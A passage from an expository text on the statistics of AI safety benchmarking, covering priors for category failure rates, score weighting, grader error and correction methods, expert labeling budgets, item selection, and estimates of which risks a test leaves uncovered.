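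Learning the prior from the results helps in extreme cases. If a model fails all ten items in one category and none elsewhere, the counts vary so much that the learned prior has almost no effect on the estimate, which stays near 100%. Moderate cases remain a problem, as with the category above whose three failures gave an estimate of 12%. If its true rate was 30%, the pooled estimate was less than half the true rate.

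A better prior allows for outliers. Suppose the tester believes that 95% of categories follow Beta(1, 49) and that 5% have a broken safeguard, with every failure rate equally likely. The estimate then weighs the two possibilities by how well each explains the result:

| Failures in ten | Beta(1, 49) alone | With a 5% chance of a broken safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.8% |
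| 2 | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 23% |
| 5 | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 92% |

This prior still discounts a single failure, which is probably noise, but keeps the estimate close to the observed rate when there are five. For results in between, the estimate depends on a guess about how many categories have a broken safeguard. If only 1% do, three failures give an estimate of 13% instead of 23%. Heavy-tailed distributions such as Student's *t*, which allow for occasional extreme values, have a similar effect in models that work with log-odds.

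Another reply is to pool only categories that share a cause of failure. The same filter may cover both chemical and biological weapons, so a failure in one category is a warning about the other, but is little evidence about copyright. However, smaller groups make it harder to estimate how much categories differ, and five categories of ten items each provide very little information about this. A taxonomy based on topics also may not match how the safeguards work.

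A team should publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates, whichever prior it chooses. Readers who see only a pooled estimate of 7% can't object to the prior, because they don't know that the raw count was 3 of 10.

The most convincing response is to write more items for the categories where failures appear. Suppose a team writes 30 new items for every category with two or more failures, and flags the category if the model fails at least five of the new ones. If all 30 categories have a true rate of 5%, this takes about 78 new items on average, and the chance of any false alarm is 4%. A category with a true rate of 30% has an 83% chance of being flagged, compared with 35% under Bonferroni's correction. At a true rate of 20%, the chance rises from 12% to 46%. Because the final decision uses only new items, chance failures in the first round don't count toward it. This method misses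 any bad category that had fewer than two failures in the first round, so a team may want to write extra items for the most severe harms regardless of the first-round results.

### Detail against precision

Broader categories contain more items but can hide differences within them. DiagSafe, the test of 3,489 items that Li and colleagues generated with language models, has three levels of detail. If its items were independent, they would give roughly this precision:

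| Level | Categories | Average items in each | Margin at a failure rate of 20% | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiagSafe, first | 11 | 317 | ± 4 points | 0.9% |
| DiagSafe, second | 34 | 103 | ± 8 points | 2.9% |
| DiagSafe, third | 84 | 42 | ± 12 points | 6.9% |
| Running example | 30 | 10 | ± 23 points | 26% |

Li and colleagues use the levels to argue that models with similar overall failure rates fail in different categories. They compare three models with overall rates between 18.6% and 20.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest overall rate but the lowest rate on weapons of mass destruction, 13.7%, against 18.8% for MiniMax-M3. The three models were within 0.3 percentage points of one another on crime and violence, but 8.3 points apart on animal welfare, a subcategory of crime and violence. The largest gap was on radiological and nuclear risks, where rates ranged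 from 11.6% to 26.0%.

That largest gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages correspond to about 5 failures in 43 responses for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 8 in 45 for Kimi-K2.6 and 13 in 50 for MiniMax-M3. A test of whether all three share one failure rate gives a p-value of 0.20, before correcting for the choice of the largest of 34 gaps. The rates are published without uncertainty intervals. Comparing the models prompt by prompt might give a clearer answer, but the published rates aren't detailed enough for that.

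The general claim is better supported than this example. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B failed on fewer items overall than MiniMax-M3 (12.1% against 18.9%), but on more of the items about the sex industry and its products (34.4% against 11.7%). With about 128 items in that category, the difference would remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 34 categories and all 55 pairs of the 11 models, assuming independent items. A much smaller test could easily have missed it, because at these rates ten items would produce three or four failures for GPT-OSS-120B and about one for MiniMax-M3.

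### Weights in the overall score

An overall score is a weighted average of the category failure rates. The weights are usually equal, which limits how much any one category can affect the score. In the running example, a model that fails every nerve agent item and no others scores 3.3%, so it would pass a release rule that requires an average below 5%.

*Prevalence weights* reflect how often each kind of request occurs in use, which the developer has to estimate from other sources. They are suited to predicting how many failures users will see. *Severity weights* reflect how much harm a failure does, which is a value judgment. The choice can reverse a comparison. The two models described earlier each fail 10 of the 300 items, A across ten categories and B in a single, much rarer one. Prevalence weights favor B, but severity weights favor A if a failure in B's category counts 1,000 times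 as much as one in any other.

| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Severity | 0.1% | 97% |

Expected harm depends on both prevalence and severity, so the natural weight is their product. Model A fails 100 times as often in use as Model B, so B does more total harm only if a failure in its category is more than 100 times as bad. A tester may not know exactly how much worse it is, but can often tell whether the ratio is above or below 100.

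Weights also affect the score's precision. If the categories have similar failure rates, the variance of the score is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. When one category gets half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, 300 items are about as informative as 39 equally weighted ones. With the severity weights in the table, the score depends almost entirely on ten items.

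An average can hide large differences between categories. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tested the model Mistral-Large in three setups on 300 requests from HarmBench. In the first setup, the model complied with 35.0% of requests overall, but the rate ranged from 4.0% for harassment to 72.3% for misinformation. Weighting the six categories equally, instead of by their number of items, would lower the overall rate to about 30%. In the other two setups, the overall rates were 14.0% and 20.7%. Cybercrime accounted for three quarters of the difference between those two, while the rate for chemical and biological weapons was 3.6% in both.

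Longjohn and colleagues suggest plotting which model scores highest under every possible set of task weights, with gray areas where the difference is too small to say which model is better. An image model that ranked sixth on average accuracy scored highest whenever tasks with structured images, such as judging the distance to an object, had most of the weight.

Severity can also vary within a category, since one response may hint at a method and another explain it in full. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives a Bayesian formula for graded results. If grade *k* has severity *s*ₖ, occurs *n*ₖ times and has a prior count of αₖ, the estimated score is

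Σ *s*ₖ(αₖ + *n*ₖ) / Σ (αₖ + *n*ₖ)

Suppose seven of ten responses are harmless, two have a severity of 0.3 and one has a severity of 1. The average severity is 0.16, and adding a prior count of one for each grade raises it to 0.22. With so few items, even a prior meant to be neutral changes the score considerably.

The worst harms need a separate limit, whatever weights are chosen. One such limit would allow at most one failure in ten in each severe category. A model with a true failure rate of 50% in a category would break this limit about 99% of the time. A model with a true rate of 5% would break it 9% of the time in each such category, and a second set of items could then settle whether the failures were bad luck.

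## Grading errors and how to spend an annotation budget

So far, every verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" has counted as correct, but graders make mistakes. A grader's *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, *f*, is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the share of all responses that the grader flags is

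*g* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose a language model acting as the grader (a "judge") has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it grades 100,000 responses from a model with a true failure rate of 0.1%. The judge flags 90 of the 100 failures, along with 999 of the 99,900 safe responses. The observed failure rate is 1.09%, about 11 times the true one, and only about 8% of the flagged responses are real failures.

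| True failure rate | Share of responses flagged | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 96% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% |

At a failure rate of 10%, missed failures and false alarms almost cancel out, so the same judge looks excellent. A developer who validates a judge on a model that fails often can easily conclude that it will also work on a model that rarely fails.

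False positives make clean results rare. Even if a model never fails, this judge has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of its 300 responses. Missed failures make clean results more common and therefore weaker evidence. With a sensitivity of 90% and no false positives, the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result on 300 items rises from 0.99% to 1.1%. With a sensitivity of 50%, it rises to 2%.

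Grading errors also make it harder to compare models. With perfect grading, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 items per model. With this judge, the measured rates would be 1.89% and 1.45%, and detecting the difference would take about 13,000 items per model.

### Correcting the failure rate afterwards

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true failure rate:

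*p* = (*g* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a judge's sensitivity and specificity in the same way, to correct the score without changing the judge. Improving the judge then makes the corrected score more precise.

If the judge flags 6 of 300 responses, the corrected failure rate is 1.1%. If it flags 2, the corrected rate is −0.4%, which is impossible, so in practice it is set to zero.

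The larger problem is that testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from responses that experts have also graded. Suppose the judge has graded so many responses that the tester knows *g* is 1.09%, and experts have checked 300 safe responses to measure *f*. If the judge wrongly flagged three of them, the corrected failure rate is the true one, 0.1%. If it flagged two, the corrected rate is 0.47%, and if it flagged four, −0.28%. To reduce the standard error to half the true failure rate, experts would have to check about 50,000 safe responses. They could reach the same precision by ignoring the judge and counting the failures in about 4,000 random responses.

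Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to stabilize the correction. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using both the responses that experts graded and the much larger set that only the judge graded. They also confine each error rate to a plausible range, a 75% Beta-posterior interval computed from the expert labels, which narrows as labels accumulate. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. Both versions introduce some bias when the true error rate lies outside the range, which can happen fairly often with a 75% interval.

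Corrections are riskier when comparing models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind a correction may hold better for one model than for another. Suppose models A and B both fail 1% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of A's safe responses and 2% of B's, perhaps because B discusses dangerous subjects more openly before refusing. If a tester corrects both scores using the judge's error rates on A, the results are 1% for A and 2.1% for B. Grading more responses would only make the tester more confident in this false difference. Each model therefore needs its own expert-checked sample, which multiplies the cost.

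### How much experts and judges disagree

Expert labels are imperfect as well. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,000 records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, built to test how well graders recognize unsafe behavior. About half the records are unsafe, and each of these is also labeled with the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. Three computer science graduate students with a background in agent safety independently labeled 50 unsafe records. Their labels matched the final, audited ones 84.7% of the time for both the source of the risk and the harm, and 67.3% of the time for the way the agent failed.

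The lower figure is unsurprising because graders chose among 14 ways of failing, some with similar meanings, but it still matters for category results. If graders put a third of failures in the wrong category, a category with six real failures would keep only about four, and the other two would be counted in other categories. Tests that assign each item to a category in advance avoid most of this problem, but tests of agents often can't do this because the kind of failure depends on what the agent does.

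These figures don't show how often experts agree on whether a response is safe, because all 50 records were unsafe. In a separate audit of all 1,000 records, five reviewers changed only 5 of the safe/unsafe verdicts but 165 of the more detailed labels, which suggests that the verdicts are much more reliable. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, and people who see a proposed answer tend to accept it, so independent reviewers would probably have disagreed more.

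Model judges did much worse on these records. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since replaced by stronger models, had the highest F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. It flagged 87% of the unsafe records, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. On ATBench, 68.5% of its flags were correct. If the same error rates applied to an agent that fails 1% of the time, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Gemini-3-Flash caught 71% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged about 18% of the safe ones, so a larger share of its flags would be correct when failures are rare, despite its lower F1. Both judges would probably have fewer false positives on ordinary tasks, because many of the safe records are versions of an unsafe scenario in which the agent handles the danger correctly.

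The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade all of them under 12 prompts. Every prompt defined harm the same way. Some told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately and others asked for an overall verdict, and some gave the judge the role of an expert. Zhang worded each combination in three ways.

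DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a gap of 24.2 percentage points. Rephrasing the prompt while keeping its structure and role changed the rate by up to 20.1 points. The usual sampling margin for 400 items at a rate of 25% is about 4 points either way, and writing more items would reduce that margin but not the variation between prompts. The effect was much smaller for some models, such as GPT-4.1, whose rate changed by only 2.1 points. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest under nearly every prompt, but models in the middle often changed places.

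Most of the variation seems to come from copyright requests. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and none for harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six-model average varied. People reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the variation in this category looks more like the result of an unclear standard than of a poor judge. The 4.3-point variation for chemical and biological requests is still large relative to their average rate of 5.5%.

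The experiment shows that a published failure rate means little without the judge's exact instructions. It doesn't show which prompt is most accurate, because Zhang had no expert labels for these responses. Zhang suggests reporting the range of results across several wordings of the judge's prompt, which is cheap because it needs no new items or responses.

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with experts. This figure is nearly useless for rare failures, because if the true failure rate is 0.1%, a judge that calls every response safe agrees with the experts 99.9% of the time. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even a judge that agrees with the truth 99% of the time can overestimate or underestimate a model's rate by up to one percentage point, and that this error can differ between models. Without further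 assumptions, the judge's ranking of two models is reliable only if their true rates differ by more than 2 points. The paper also uses GPT-4's answers to a multiple-choice exam, 84% of them correct, to score Claude Sonnet and a series of imaginary, strictly better versions of it. This reversed the true ranking, because the better versions correctly answered questions that GPT-4 had got wrong.

### What expert labels cost

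Published figures for the cost of specialist labeling are scarce. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 million for CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labeled and experienced attorneys reviewed. That is roughly $3,900 per contract, and at that price the 300 items in the running example would cost about $1.2 million. This estimate is probably far too high for most safety tests, because a contract is much longer than a typical safety prompt, but perhaps not for long agent tasks.

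Expert grading can cost more than the one-time expense of writing the items, because it recurs with every new model. Suppose experts earn $150 an hour, need four hours to write and check an item, and take ten minutes to grade a response. Writing 300 items costs $180,000, and grading one model's response to each item costs $7,500. But if 20 models each respond to every item ten times, grading all 60,000 responses would cost $1.5 million. This is why testers use model judges despite their errors.

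### More items or more raters

A tester with a fixed number of expert labels can label many items once or fewer items several times. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, show that one label per item is best for finding the better of two classifiers (programs that sort inputs into two classes). They prove this for large budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception for small ones.

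The intuition is simple. Let *q* be the probability that a label is correct. Labeling errors shrink the expected gap between the classifiers' scores to 2*q* − 1 times its true size. A majority vote of three raters is correct with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which makes the expected gap larger by a factor of

1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Having three raters label each item and taking the majority vote makes the gap easier to detect by a factor of at most 1.5, or 1.32 if each rater is right 80% of the time. Using the same number of labels to grade three times as many items once each makes it easier to detect by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

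The result holds only if each label is right more often than not and the errors don't systematically favor the worse classifier. Dorner and Hardt note that it can fail when unlabeled items are expensive, as they usually are in expert-built safety tests. By the same reasoning, if raters are right 80% of the time, three raters per item are better than one when an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. The threshold rises to about 4 times for raters who are right 90% of the time and 9 times for those who are right 95% of the time. In the invented budget, an item costs as much as 24 labels, so three raters would be better in all these cases.

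Dorner and Hardt compare both classifiers with the same label, so a wrong label cancels out wherever the classifiers agree. In a safety test, experts grade each model's response separately, so a false alarm about one model doesn't cancel out. When failures are rare, most grading errors are false alarms, and a majority vote removes most of them. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time, make independent errors and compare models that fail about 1% of the time. Three labels on each of 800 responses per model are about as informative as single labels on 3,000, and take only 2,400 labels. If the models fail about 20% of the time, matching the 3,000 single labels takes three labels on each of about 1,900 responses, or 5,700 labels.

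Asking for two more opinions only when the first rater flags a response is even cheaper. At a failure rate of 1%, this takes an average of 1.2 labels per response and gives about 3.5 times as much information per label as single ratings do.

These calculations assume that rating errors are independent, but a strict rater tends to be strict on every item, so that rater's errors are correlated. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied this with real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one dataset, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. The researchers resampled these ratings to simulate an ideal model, then randomly changed 30% of the ratings to simulate a worse one. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two apart.

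Pandita and colleagues compared the models by how closely their spread of ratings matched the human spread. The smallest design that worked used 1,000 ratings, with 100 raters per conversation. In an analysis that did not track raters across conversations, 40 raters seemed to be enough. They therefore advise test builders to consider using more raters per item. On a dataset of toxic comments, however, one rater per comment was still the best design for comparing majority verdicts, although accounting for raters' habits raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

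The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different aims and different ways of assigning raters. A single rating per item can't show how opinion is divided, but it can work well for estimating the rate of majority verdicts if many different people supply the ratings. The raters of toxic comments worked in batches of 20, so 2,500 comments with one rating each would involve about 125 batches, each with its own rater. In the safety dataset, everyone judged every conversation, so one rating per conversation would mean that one person graded the whole test.

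Raters are another kind of cluster, like templates. If a different specialist grades each of the 30 categories in the running example, the tester can't tell whether a category's high failure rate comes from the model or from a strict grader. When the subject allows it, a tester should give each rater items from many categories. If only one person knows enough to grade a category, having all the raters grade a few shared items would at least show who is unusually strict.

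Adding more model judges helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on whether one sentence follows from another and on similar reasoning tasks for which many human labels exist. Measured by their errors, the 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes. By the design-effect formula, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.45 between judges' errors. At that correlation, a panel of three would be worth about 1.6 votes. Replacing one or two of the most accurate judges in a small panel with less similar ones made the panel more diverse and slightly more accurate. The questions weren't about dangerous requests, so the numbers may differ for safety tests, but a majority vote of three models is still weaker than one of three independent experts.

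### Which categories get the items

Ten items per category is a convenient design but rarely the most precise one for the overall failure rate. The result for a category that almost never fails, or almost always fails, varies little from sample to sample, so a few items are enough. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives category *k* a number of items proportional to

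*w*ₖ × √(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ))

where *w*ₖ is the category's weight in the overall score and *p*ₖ its expected failure rate. If items cost different amounts, the tester also divides by the square root of the cost, so a category whose items cost four times as much gets half as many.

Suppose a tester expects failure rates of 30% in three of the 30 categories and 1% in the other 27. If every category counts equally toward the overall failure rate, each of the three gets about 34 items and each of the others about 7. The standard error of the overall rate is then 0.78 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if the items were spread evenly. An even spread would need 490 items to reach the same precision.

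How items are divided among categories matters even more when the categories have unequal weights. If one category has half the total weight and failure rates are similar across categories, giving that category 150 of the 300 items raises the effective sample size from 39 back to 300.

This method estimates the overall failure rate more precisely but the rates for some individual categories less precisely. If a category shows no failures on seven items, the upper bound on its failure rate is 35%, compared with 26% for ten items. If nerve agents were among the 27 categories with few expected failures, most safety teams would want more items there. The formula also depends on guesses about failure rates, and a category expected never to fail would get no items at all. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum for every category, with a higher one for severe harms, and distribute the remaining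 items by the formula.

### Correcting many model labels with a few expert labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same idea as the Rogan-Gladen correction but doesn't need separate estimates of a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. The judge grades a large number of responses, and experts also grade a small random sample. The estimate is

judge's failure rate on the large set + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the small set)

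Suppose the judge flags 1.89% of 10,000 responses. In a random sample of 300 other responses, the judge flags six (2%) and experts find three failures (1%). The estimated failure rate is 1.89% + (1% − 2%) = 0.89%. Because the experts' sample is random, the estimate is correct on average, no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

The prediction-powered estimate isn't always more precise than the expert labels alone. With a true failure rate of 0.1% and the judge from the start of this section, it would have about ten times the variance of the experts' own estimate, because the correction term consists mostly of the judge's false alarms. A weighted average of the two estimates, with the best weights, is never less precise than the expert labels alone. The prediction-powered estimate gets a little under half the weight at a failure rate of 1%, and about 8% at a failure rate of 0.1%.

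The best possible gain in precision depends only on the correlation *r* between the judge's verdicts and the experts':

gain = 1 / (1 − *r*²)

A gain of 2 means that each expert label is worth two. For a judge with sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*,

*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*)² / [*g*(1 − *g*)]

With the judge in the example, the gain is a factor of about 5 at a failure rate of 10%, but only 1.7 at 1% and 1.08 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, 300 expert labels with the judge's help are worth about 324 without it, however many responses the judge grades.

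Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method that combines its verdicts with expert labels on randomly chosen responses can give a more precise estimate than twice as many expert labels would give alone. In a safety test, this condition means that the judge mislabels responses at least as often as the model fails. That is usually the case when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, for example, a judge would have to mislabel fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses to avoid the limit. The researchers focused mainly on new models that may be better than any available judge. In experiments on a multiple-choice exam and a test of conversation, they found that judges more than doubled the effective number of expert labels only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

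### Sending flagged responses to experts

The limit applies to expert labels placed at random. A tester can do better by having experts look more often where the judge has raised an alarm. Flagged and unflagged responses then become two groups, and Neyman allocation determines how to divide the labels between them. If the judge has graded a very large number of responses, the gain over random labeling is

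1 / [√(*s* × *f*) + √((1 − *s*)(1 − *f*))]²

The failure rate doesn't appear in this formula, so the gain doesn't disappear as failures become rarer.

| True failure rate | Gain, expert labels placed at random | Gain, labels divided between flagged and unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.08 | 6.0 |

The best division gives about 23% of the labels to flagged responses, which make up only 1% to 2% of all responses at the two lower failure rates. Most labels still go to unflagged responses, because the failures the judge missed are among them.

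The gain is an average over many repetitions and may not appear with a small budget. At a failure rate of 0.1%, experts with 300 labels would check about 70 flagged and 230 unflagged responses. Only about one in 9,900 unflagged responses is a failure, so they would almost certainly find none among the 230. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 1.4%, which is worse than the 0.99% bound from 300 random responses if none is a failure. Dividing the labels in this way therefore helps to estimate the failure rate but not to show that it is low.

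Checking flagged responses is a far better way to find failures than checking random ones. A set of 300 flagged responses would contain about 25 failures, compared with an average of 0.3 in 300 random responses. The judge would have to grade about 27,500 responses to produce 300 flags, but that costs little compared with paying experts for their time.

If experts check every flag, false positives don't affect the result, and the only unknown left is how many failures the judge misses. A tester can estimate this by giving the judge responses that experts have already identified as failures. If it catches 45 of 50, its sensitivity is probably between 79% and 96%, and a confirmed failure rate of 0.09% corresponds to a true rate of roughly 0.09% to 0.11%. This takes much less expert time than checking unflagged responses at random. The estimate is reliable only if the known failures resemble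 the unknown ones, so the tester shouldn't use failures that the same judge found.

### Choosing the most informative items

Another way to save money is to grade fewer responses. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates how much each item reveals about the model that answers it. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, apply it to six safety benchmarks. They assume that each model has a single level of safety, θ, and that its probability of responding safely to item *j* is

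1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(θ − *b*ⱼ)))

Here *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty and *a*ⱼ is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. If *P* is this probability, the item's information about θ is *a*ⱼ²*P*(1 − *P*). So an item is most informative when it discriminates well and the model is about equally likely to pass or fail it. In the adaptive version, the tester estimates θ after each response and picks the most informative remaining item.

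The researchers estimated the item parameters from the results of 29 to 82 models per benchmark, leaving out ten models each time to test the method. They counted a short test as successful if its ranking of those ten models correlated with the full benchmark's ranking at 0.90 or higher.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items needed with adaptive selection | Correlation with the same number of random items |
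|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Where adaptive selection succeeded, it needed 80% to 99.9% fewer items than the full benchmark. Using the same well-chosen items for every model saved nearly as much. But random selection worked just as well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items were enough.

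Ranking models successfully is a modest goal. With ten models, a correlation of 0.90 still allows two pairs of models, each two ranks apart, to swap places. The short test also doesn't estimate a failure rate, since by design it overrepresents items on which models differ. And six items leave most of the 314 risk categories in AIR-Bench untested.

The assumption that a model has a single safety level is also doubtful. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that a model may refuse direct requests for harmful material but be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document. They also removed items from their fixed sets when the models hardly differed on them. An item about nerve agents that every current model handles safely is useless for ranking those models, but it may reveal a broken safeguard in the next one. Item response theory therefore suits cheap, frequent comparisons during development,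 when a team mainly wants to know whether one version is generally safer than another, but it is a poor basis for dropping severe categories from a test before release.

The method reduces the work of grading items but not of writing them, and it needs results from many earlier models. A team with a new 300-item test would have to run all the items on many models before shortening the test.

### Learning from many judges at once

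Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, reduce the number of human labels instead of the number of items. They arrange all the ratings in a three-dimensional table, or *tensor*, with one dimension each for models, prompts and raters, and treat humans as one more rater. They assume that a small number of hidden skills explains the whole table. The ability of model *m* on prompt *i*, as rater *j* sees it, is

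Σ (over skills *l*) θ(*m*, *l*) × α(*i*, *l*) × γ(*j*, *l*)

where θ is how good the model is at the skill, α is how much the prompt requires it and γ is how much the rater cares about it. The researchers used ten skills.

They fit this formula in two stages. First, they use ratings from many model judges to estimate the values for models, prompts and judges. Then they keep those values fixed and use a small set of human labels to estimate only how much humans care about each skill and where humans draw the lines between grades. The second stage needs little data because it has so few unknowns.

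With 10% of the human labels, the method could separate models within categories on two benchmarks, one for image generation and one for text. The text benchmark had 2,780 human labels, so 10% is about 280, or less than one for every two prompts. That would be far too few to rank models by category without the method. The method also predicted human ratings better than methods that used human labels alone.

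The savings depend on the judges detecting what humans care about. If no judge recognizes a kind of harm, none of the ten skills will represent it, and human labels can't add it later because the skills are already fixed. In simulations, the method still worked when the judges shared a bias but were otherwise diverse. It did badly when they were nearly identical and disagreed with humans. The simpler confidence intervals can also be too narrow because they treat the values from the first stage as exact, though the paper provides a slower method that includes this uncertainty.

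Both benchmarks involved judgments of quality, where every label carries some information, and neither was a safety test. In a safety test with a 1% failure rate, 280 human labels would include only about three failures, which is very little evidence of how experts differ from the judges.

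## Which risks the items cover and whether benchmarks agree

A confidence interval applies only to the kinds of failure that a test includes. If a model passes all 300 items in the running example, the upper bound on its failure rate across the 30 categories is 0.99%. The bound would be the same even if the model helped everyone who asked about a thirty-first kind of harm that the specialists never thought of. Passing more items in the original 30 categories would lower the bound further without revealing this problem.

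Most safety benchmarks include only harms that people already know about. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and sorted them by the kind of risk they test:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Risks that people expect but don't yet fully understand | 33 | 16% |
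| Problems well documented in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 | 2% |
| Risks that nobody had anticipated | 2 | 1% |

Of the 210 benchmarks, only 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out. 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, so a minor lapse counts as much as a catastrophic one. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

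A test of known dangers has to contain items about known dangers, so the 81% figure is not a criticism in itself. The 34% figure is harder to excuse, because a list of omitted risks takes almost no effort to write, and without one a reader can easily take a good score as evidence about every risk.

Counting the benchmarks on a risk can also give a false sense of security. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 agent benchmarks into ten types of risk. Seven mainly test risks to an agent's memory, but none tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarizes a long conversation to save space, which has happened in real use. None of the 40 mainly tests robustness, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request.

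### Estimating the share of unseen failure types

Under the right conditions, a team can estimate how much it has missed. The method comes from work that the statistician I. J. Good did with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking center, and published in 1953, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Suppose a team collects 200 failures at random from real use and sorts them by type, and 25 of the types appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

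types seen once / total findings = 25/200 = 12.5%

To see why, we can imagine removing one of the 200 findings at random. If no other finding has the same type, the removed one would have been new to someone who had seen only the remaining 199. This is true of 25 of the 200 findings.

The algebra gives the same answer. If a type has probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from *N* independent findings and then appears in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*. The expected share of the *N* findings that are the only example of that type is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). These two quantities differ by at most 1/*N* when summed over all types.

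*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for this estimate. With 95% probability, the error is no larger than

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/*N*)

With 200 findings, the guaranteed margin is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true figure of up to 49%. The margin is this wide because it has to hold for every possible mix of types, but the usual error is much smaller. The count of 25 would typically vary by about five between samples, which changes the estimate by 2.5 points. Guaranteeing a margin of 5 points would take about 10,300 findings.

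The method fails on a list that experts chose, because the estimate then depends on how they designed the test and gives no information about which harms exist. The running example has ten items in every category, so no category appears exactly once and the estimate of unseen types is 0%. If the experts had written one item for each of 300 harms, the estimate would be 100%.

Findings from red teaming are closer to a random sample, but similar findings cluster together. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* checked the Good-Turing estimate against real text and found it somewhat off, probably because words that appear once tend to reappear soon afterwards. Testers also reuse what works. Suppose 20 testers each discover a different trick and use it ten times. No trick appears only once among their 200 findings, so the estimate is 0%, even though every tester has found something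 new. Counting one finding per tester raises the estimate to 100%, because each of the 20 tricks then appears once.

Even a valid estimate covers only how often new types of failure will turn up, without accounting for their severity. An unseen type that occurs once in a million failures adds almost nothing to the 12.5%, however severe it is. The figure also depends on how finely the team divides failures into types, because merging similar types leaves fewer that appear only once.

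### Test inputs and real inputs

A test can include a category and still represent it poorly if users' requests differ from the specialists' prompts. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another set unless some assumption links the two. For example, if a model failed whenever a request was in Swahili, a test written in English would find no failures, but the model could fail on nearly every request in a country where people write to it in Swahili.

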